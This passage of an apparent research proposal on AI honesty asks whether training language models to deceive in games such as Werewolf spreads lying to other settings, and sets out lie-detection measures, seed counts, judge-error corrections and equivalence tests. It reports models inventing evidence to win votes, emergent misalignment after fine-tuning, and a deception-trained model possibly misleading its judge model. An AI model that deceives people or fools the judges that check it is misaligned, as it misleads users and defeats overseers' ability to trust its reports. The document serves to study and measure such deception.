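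It would also help to include a separate set of honest mistakes, such as a supplier misreading the log and giving the wrong day. A good lie detector should flag these statements less often than deliberate lies, while a model that had only become better at spotting errors would flag both.

For each item, the researchers can ask the model how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the speaker is lying. They can then calculate *d*′ at a fixed cut-off and the AUROC over all cut-offs. Both are useful because *d*′ assumes that the scores for lies and truths follow normal curves of equal width, and a model's scores may not. If a model flags every lie in a set of 100, *z*(100%) is infinite, so a common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of lies, which gives a hit rate of 100.5/101.

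Several existing collections contain suitable lies told by models. DishonestQA consists of the factual questions and answers that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used to train probes. Hopkins and colleagues' transcripts cover many more kinds of lie. The examples in *The Point of No Return* are already balanced between lies and honest replies. The file reviews used to measure overclaiming most closely resemble a practical use.

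| Material | Who is speaking | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| DishonestQA | A model told to be honest or dishonest | The model may simply know the answers |
| Hopkins and colleagues' transcripts | Open models in 12 settings | About a quarter of the labels changed on review |
| *The Point of No Return* | Models giving advice, selling and negotiating | The bluffing game has to be removed |
| File-review reports | Agents describing their own work | Honest and misleading reports need balancing |
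| New personal accounts | Human volunteers | Researchers have to collect and check them |

The lies must come from people because a model trained against other models might learn only how models lie. Zhang and colleagues caution that success against language models doesn't establish success with people. Researchers could ask each volunteer for one true and one invented account of a recent journey, and pay a bonus if a reader believes both. Tickets or receipts would confirm the true accounts. A pilot could use existing collections of genuine and invented hotel reviews.

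### Whether the skill is likely to leave the game

The closest evidence on transfer is discouraging. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and believe. Spotting a lie often depends on this ability, since the listener has to consider what the speaker knows and what they want others to think. Sarangi and Salam trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models Zhang and colleagues used, on seven combinations of three question sets. None of the sets were games, but their questions had clear right answers, as does the question of who is a werewolf.

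The model became very good at the kinds of question it had practised. Training only on FANToM, which asks about conversations that people join and leave, raised its accuracy on that test from 27% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, a set of stories that no version had trained on, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it was asked to reason step by step.

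Even a new question format removed the gain. The FANToM model was trained on yes-or-no questions about characters' beliefs. When asked to list the characters who knew something or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

Another result suggests that the models had instead learned patterns in how the stories were generated, as Sarangi and Salam think. Questions about beliefs normally get harder with each added layer, as in "Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Carla thinks...". The untrained model scored 66% on one layer and 34% on four. After training on one, two and three layers, it scored 73% on one layer and 94% on four, although it had never practised four. A real improvement in reasoning about beliefs seems a less likely explanation, because the four-layer questions should have been the hardest.

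This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, with 900 training examples from each set, and a larger model or a more varied game might do better. Werewolf also makes it somewhat harder for a model to rely on fixed patterns, because the other players can change what they say. Still, game training will most likely make a small model much better at finding werewolves but little or no better at judging whether a supplier's email is honest.

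If that happens, researchers can add two intermediate tests to find where the improvement stopped. In the first, the model reads Werewolf transcripts but judges single statements instead of naming roles. In the second, it judges single statements from a different deduction game. A model that fails the first test has probably learned only how to answer the question about roles. If it passes both but fails on the emails, it has learned something about deduction games in general.

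### Training detection without training lies

Training the model in truthful roles is the obvious way to seek better lie detection without the risk of teaching it to deceive. The study needs an ordinary villager who has to work out who the Werewolf is. The informed villager, the main control for dishonesty, isn't suitable because it starts the game already knowing this.

An ordinary villager also speaks, though, and the crewmates trained by Sarkar and colleagues showed that a player on the honest side may invent evidence if doing so wins votes. A group that only reads would be a safer choice. It would get the same transcripts as the villager and be rewarded for identifying the werewolves, as in Zhang's reading task, but it would never send messages to other players, so it could not be rewarded for lying. If this group learned to detect lies as well as the villager did, there would be little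 reason to include speaking in the training.

The study should also check whether any training is needed. When Zhang and colleagues had untrained models keep an explicit record of their beliefs about hidden roles, the village's win rate rose for all five models, including from 24% to 32% for Qwen2.5-7B. A similar instruction might help a model judge ordinary statements. The fairest comparison for the trained model is therefore the untrained model with the best prompt the researchers can find, since changing a prompt doesn't risk changing the model's character elsewhere.

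Even the model trained to detect lies needs the full set of honesty tests, because learning to understand other minds can make it easier to deceive them. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report that three-year-olds who had been unable to lie began to deceive consistently after lessons about what other people think. Children taught about physical concepts instead were significantly less likely to lie.

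The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes an experiment in which a child hid a candy under one of two cups, and an adult asked where it was and then looked wherever the child pointed. The researchers selected 42 children who had told the truth ten times out of ten, even though this lost them the candy every time. Over six sessions, one group learned, for example, that somebody who hasn't looked inside a pencil box will expect to find pencils in it, whatever it really contains. Nobody taught these children to lie, but when they played the hiding game again, they lied more often than the control group, and the difference lasted for at least a month.

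The children's lies were confined to a game that they could win only by lying, so the experiment doesn't show that they became less honest with their parents. They also gained an ability they had apparently lacked, whereas a language model can already lie when prompted to. The link between lying and understanding other people's minds is also less settled than this experiment suggests. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 children over about eight months. They found that understanding that people want different things, or may not know something, predicted how the children's lying developed, but understanding false beliefs did not.

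The analogous result in a model would be that it detects lies better and deceives better when told to, but lies unprompted as often as before. Researchers can check for this by running the honesty tests in three versions: no instruction, an instruction to be honest, and an instruction to deceive.

The connection may also run the other way. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* reports a 2018 experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 42 preschool children played a similar hiding game over four days. The half who were taught to deceive the adult improved on tests of theory of mind and self-control, while those who played without the lessons did not. The Minion, trained only to mislead, might also get better at detecting lies, so the researchers should give it the detection test along with the villager and the reader. If the Minion improved more than the reader,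 a developer would face a trade-off between detection and honesty. If the reader improved at least as much, the developer could get the benefit without rewarding the model for lying.

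## Sample size, uncertainty and how to read the results

Once the Minion and its matched control have taken the honesty tests, the estimate of spread is

effect = (*D*(after) − *D*(before)) − (*C*(after) − *C*(before)),

where *D* is the lie rate of the group trained to deceive and *C* is the control's. Suppose the Minion's lie rate rises from 30% to 38% and the informed villager's from 30% to 35%. The effect is then 8 − 5 = 3 points, not 8.

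The two groups share a "before" score, so it cancels and the effect is 38 − 35 = 3 percentage points. The starting score still affects how to interpret that difference. If it had been 38%, the control would have become more honest while the Minion hadn't changed.

### Count training runs, not questions

Suppose the researchers train one Minion and one informed villager and collect 10,000 answers from each. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 4.3 points for the difference. That interval excludes zero, but it only describes how these two models would do on more questions of the same kind. With another seed, the Minion would play different games and might find a different way to win. More questions can't show how much that would change the result, so the unit of repetition has to be the training run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement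 learning for language models, likewise bases the number of seeds only on the spread between independent runs.

Results vary a lot between repeated runs of game training. In the four Werewolf runs by Zhang and colleagues, the reward for reading hidden roles rose by 20.2, 17.4, 35.7 and 14.8 points. The average gain is 22 points and the standard deviation is about 9.4, so the 95% interval for the average runs from about 7 to 37 points.

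In four runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the Minion's vote steering gained 16.5, 7.0, 26.3 and 10.9 points. The study's headline figure for this model, 11.8, comes from two runs and matches the average of the first two, while all four average 15.2. Lie rates outside the game could vary more or less between runs than these in-game gains did.

For emergent misalignment, the broadest evidence on seeds comes from Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, mostly with two seeds each, and measured the gap in alignment on a 10-point scale. Only two models had a statistically significant gap on both seeds, and three more had one on a single seed. The table shows five of the twelve, with positive numbers meaning that insecure code did more harm:

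| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.18 |

Someone who had trained Qwen3-30B-Base only once could have reported either a clear effect or none, depending on the seed.

Other results vary less between training runs. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B three times on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and got misalignment rates of 28.2%, 29.6% and 27.6%. By contrast, *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that one training recipe for computer-use agents gave success rates from 0 to 0.86 across five seeds. The spread can also differ between outcomes of the same runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed moved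 scores more than any change to the data or recipe did, but the language the model reasoned in stayed the same in all three runs. A study of deception learned in games therefore has to measure the spread separately for each honesty test.

Giving both groups the same seed helps, but it doesn't replace repeating the training with other seeds. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned each model once per data set and gave each control the same seed as the model it was compared with. They say training randomness therefore can't explain a difference between a model and its control. This seems too strong, because a different shared seed could affect training on the two data sets differently and change the gap.

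### How many runs are enough

If lie-rate changes have a standard deviation of *s* between runs, and each group has *n* runs, the 95% interval for the effect is the estimate plus or minus

*t* × *s* × √(2 / *n*),

where *t* comes from a standard table and is about 2.3 for five runs per group and 2.0 for sixteen. With *s* = 4 points and the 3-point effect from the example, this gives:

| Runs per group | Margin of error | 95% interval | Training time for both groups |
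|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±9.1 | −6.1 to 12.1 | 4 days |
| 5 | ±5.8 | −2.8 to 8.8 | 7 days |
| 10 | ±3.8 | −0.8 to 6.8 | 13 days |
| 16 | ±2.9 | 0.1 to 5.9 | 21 days |
| 28 | ±2.1 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 37 days |

(The times assume 16 hours per run, as for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simpler games, so they are probably too low.)

Sixteen runs per group would only just separate 3 points from zero, and only if the estimate came out at exactly 3. If the true effect is 3 points, a study of that size would miss it almost half the time. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to plan for this in reinforcement learning. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size Δ, each group needs roughly

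*n* = 15.7 × *s*² / Δ²

runs, which is 28 for a 3-point effect. *What Broke & Why* gives 16 runs for a 5-point effect and about a hundred for a 2-point effect, which implies a spread of about 5 points in its own experiments.

The value of *s* has to come from a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds, and a much smaller pilot can give a badly wrong estimate. Zhang's four role-reading runs have a standard deviation of 9.4, but with so few runs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35. Some of the spread between runs is measurement noise, which asking more questions reduces. With one answer to each of 1,000 questions, a lie rate near 35% can vary by about 1.5 points between runs by chance alone.

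However, more runs don't fix a badly matched control. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. The researchers later traced most of this apparent recovery to the length of the responses in the training data. Repeating the flawed comparison a hundred times would have made the estimate more precise, but it would not have removed the effect of response length.

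### When the groups look the same

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that deception failed to spread. To support the conclusion that it didn't spread, researchers first have to state the smallest effect they would care about. They might choose 3 percentage points, which would mean 300 more lies in 10,000 situations where an assistant has a reason to lie. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects that large. In a simple, slightly strict version, the whole 95% interval has to fall between −3 and +3 points.

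If the estimate is 0.5 points and *s* is still 4, the interval is −5.3 to 6.3 with five runs per group and −2.4 to 3.4 with sixteen. Both intervals are inconclusive. With 28 runs per group, the interval is −1.6 to 2.6, and the researchers can say that any spread is probably too small for them to care about.

Epifano's study is a good model for reporting uncertainty. Epifano calls a difference directional if it is statistically significant and has the same sign in all three seeds. A difference that isn't directional is equivalent if its interval fits inside a margin fixed in advance, and unresolved otherwise. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical advice changed the misalignment rate by −1.7 points, with an interval of −5.4 to 2.0 and a margin of 1.85. Epifano labels this result unresolved and explicitly declines to interpret it as no effect.

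Schreiber and Goldstein are less careful here. They call a saved copy of a model "safe" if the gap between insecure and secure training is not statistically significant, and conclude that stopping training there avoids emergent misalignment. But the first Llama-3.1-70B run counted as showing no misalignment because its gap of 0.99 had a *p*-value of 0.051, even though the estimate was almost as large as the 1.02 that counted as misalignment in Qwen3-235B.

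Epifano sets the margins at half of a reference effect, such as the improvement from correcting the bad advice. A game study shouldn't simply use half of the positive control's effect. If the positive control's lie rate rose from 30% to nearly 100%, the margin would be about 35 points, and a severe fall in honesty could be counted as no change.

### Errors by the judge

All these calculations assume that the lie rate is measured correctly, but it usually comes from a judge model. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues re-scored the same answers from emergent misalignment experiments and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether an answer exactly at the threshold counted. Comparisons between models are more reliable. When *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) moved the threshold from 20 to 40, the average effect of a treatment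 grew from −1.6 to −6.7 points, but at least 96% of the runs kept the same sign. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure of an effect's direction while its size depends on an arbitrary threshold. This is a problem for equivalence tests, which rely on the size.

Human labels allow a correction, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. People label a sample of answers, which gives the judge's sensitivity (the share of real lies it catches) and its specificity (the share of other answers it correctly passes). The standard estimate of the true lie rate is then

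(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Correcting for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99% raises observed rates of 38% and 35% to about 44% and 40.5%, so the gap grows from 3 points to 3.6.

This assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both groups, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that by default. The assumption is especially doubtful here because a Minion trained to mislead language models may also mislead the judge. Suppose the true lie rates are 44% for the Minion and 40% for the informed villager. If the judge catches 78% of the Minion's lies and 85% of the villager's, the observed rates are 34.9% for the Minion and 34.6% for the villager, so a true difference of 4 points appears as 0.3 points.

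People should label answers from both groups without knowing which group wrote them. A few dozen labels are too few, because even with 100 known lies per group, the 7-point difference between 85% and 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points. With 500 per group, the margin is still about 5 points.

High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a benchmark's items are sound, either. DeceptionBench, one of the two benchmarks behind the results on flawed training data, has a reported 97.1% agreement with human labels. But Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive.

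Discarded answers can cause a similar problem. If a model lies in 30 of 100 answers and the judge throws out 20 others as incoherent, the lie rate rises from 30% to 37.5% (30 of 80) with no additional lies. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids this by counting filtered answers as not misaligned, so every condition has the same denominator. For a game study, it would be sensible to report the rate both ways.

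### Many tests and a plan fixed in advance

Six kinds of honesty test, each with three instructions and two wordings, give 36 results. If training had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The simplest protection against such a false positive is to name one main outcome in advance, such as the lie rate on MASK with plain wording and no instruction about honesty.

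For the rest, researchers can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The usual method, Benjamini-Hochberg, sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th of *m* with 0.05 × *k* / *m*. If only one of 36 results passes, its *p*-value must be below about 0.0014. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, seven of the 23 combinations of model and seed were significant before this correction and six after it.

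The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of test. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original emergent misalignment researchers picked their eight best-known questions after seeing that they produced interesting answers. The misalignment rate was about 20% on those eight questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect is real on both sets, but anyone who plans a game study around the larger figure will train too few models.

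A written plan should therefore fix the main outcome, the test items, the judge and its threshold, the saved copies to compare, the smallest effect of interest and the number of runs. Fixing the number of runs matters because researchers who keep adding runs until a result is significant will eventually get a significant result by chance. Epifano's plan for an experiment on cheating required an improvement of more than 21.3 points. The improvement was 21.0 points, so the paper reports the result as unresolved even though it was statistically significant.

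### What each pattern of results would mean

The table compares the Minion with the informed villager, except where it mentions the positive control. In the last column, a gain means a higher *d*′, so becoming more suspicious doesn't count as a gain by itself.

| Honesty result | Conclusion | What persona measures add | What lie-detection results add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at every distance from the game | Deception spread broadly | A shift on neutral texts suggests a change of character, and no shift suggests a habit | A gain has to be weighed against the harm |
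| Falls only with game cues | Deception spread to tasks that resemble the game | A shift on neutral texts would suggest that the tests missed something | A gain only on game transcripts would also point to a skill tied to the game |
| Worse only when told to deceive | The model is more able to deceive, but no more willing | A shift would justify more tests of unprompted lying | A gain may mean that both skills share a cause |
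| Falls equally in the control | Something other than the reward for deception caused the fall | The same shift in both groups supports this | More false alarms in both groups would point to shared suspicion |
| Falls nowhere, narrow interval | Any spread is smaller than the stated margin | A shift in the Minion alone makes this less reassuring | A gain comes at little measured cost |
| Falls nowhere, wide interval | Unresolved | A shift is a reason to train more models | A gain may be real, but its cost is unknown |
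| Falls nowhere, even in the positive control | The tests can't detect this kind of dishonesty | A shift in the positive control would show that this measure still works | A gain can't be weighed against harm |

Researchers could easily draw the second row's conclusion by mistake. Suppose the effect is 5 points with game wording and 3 with plain wording, each with a margin of error of 4. Only the first is significant, but that doesn't show that the cues mattered, because the two effects differ by only 2 points. The researchers should calculate the difference between the two wordings within each run and then test that difference across runs.

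The fourth row also requires both groups to have become less honest than the starting model, and the gap between them to pass the equivalence test. Even then, the informed villager may have learned to invent evidence, as the Among Us crewmates did, so the result wouldn't rule out the game as the cause of the drop in honesty.

### What small models can say about large ones

Most of the designs here use models with about 8 billion parameters, because dozens of runs on much larger models would cost too much. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that models this small could fail to show an effect that larger ones would. The two open models with a significant gap on both seeds have 235 and 671 billion parameters, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the proposed starting model, had no significant gap on either seed. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, larger models tended to have larger gaps (a correlation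 of 0.67). But Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a couple of very large models, or differences between model families, may account for this correlation.

A small model can show the effect if the training is strong enough. Training on reckless medical advice instead of code made all 12 models misaligned, including the small ones, and bad medical data also lowered honesty in the smaller Llama in Hu and colleagues' experiments. If an 8-billion-parameter Minion became less honest, that would be good evidence that game-trained deception can spread, though not of how much it would spread in a frontier model. A precise null result would be much weaker evidence about frontier models.

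Short training can also miss spread that would appear later. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any broader misalignment. Some may already have been present, but it clearly grew after the model had learned most of the task. Similarly, a Minion trained for 400 updates might learn to steer votes before its honesty outside the game changes.

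Frontier training also mixes games with many other tasks, some of which reward honesty, and a more capable model may better distinguish the game, where lying is allowed, from other settings. Both could reduce how much deception spreads beyond the game. But a stronger model could also learn subtler deception that the judge misses. Repeating the same training at two or three model sizes and several training lengths would show whether the effect grows with either, which is more useful for predicting frontier behaviour than one precise estimate at 8 billion parameters.

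A frontier developer could test its own model directly, but probably not many times. With two runs per group and the same 4-point spread, the margin of error would be about 17 points, so the test could detect only a very large fall in honesty.
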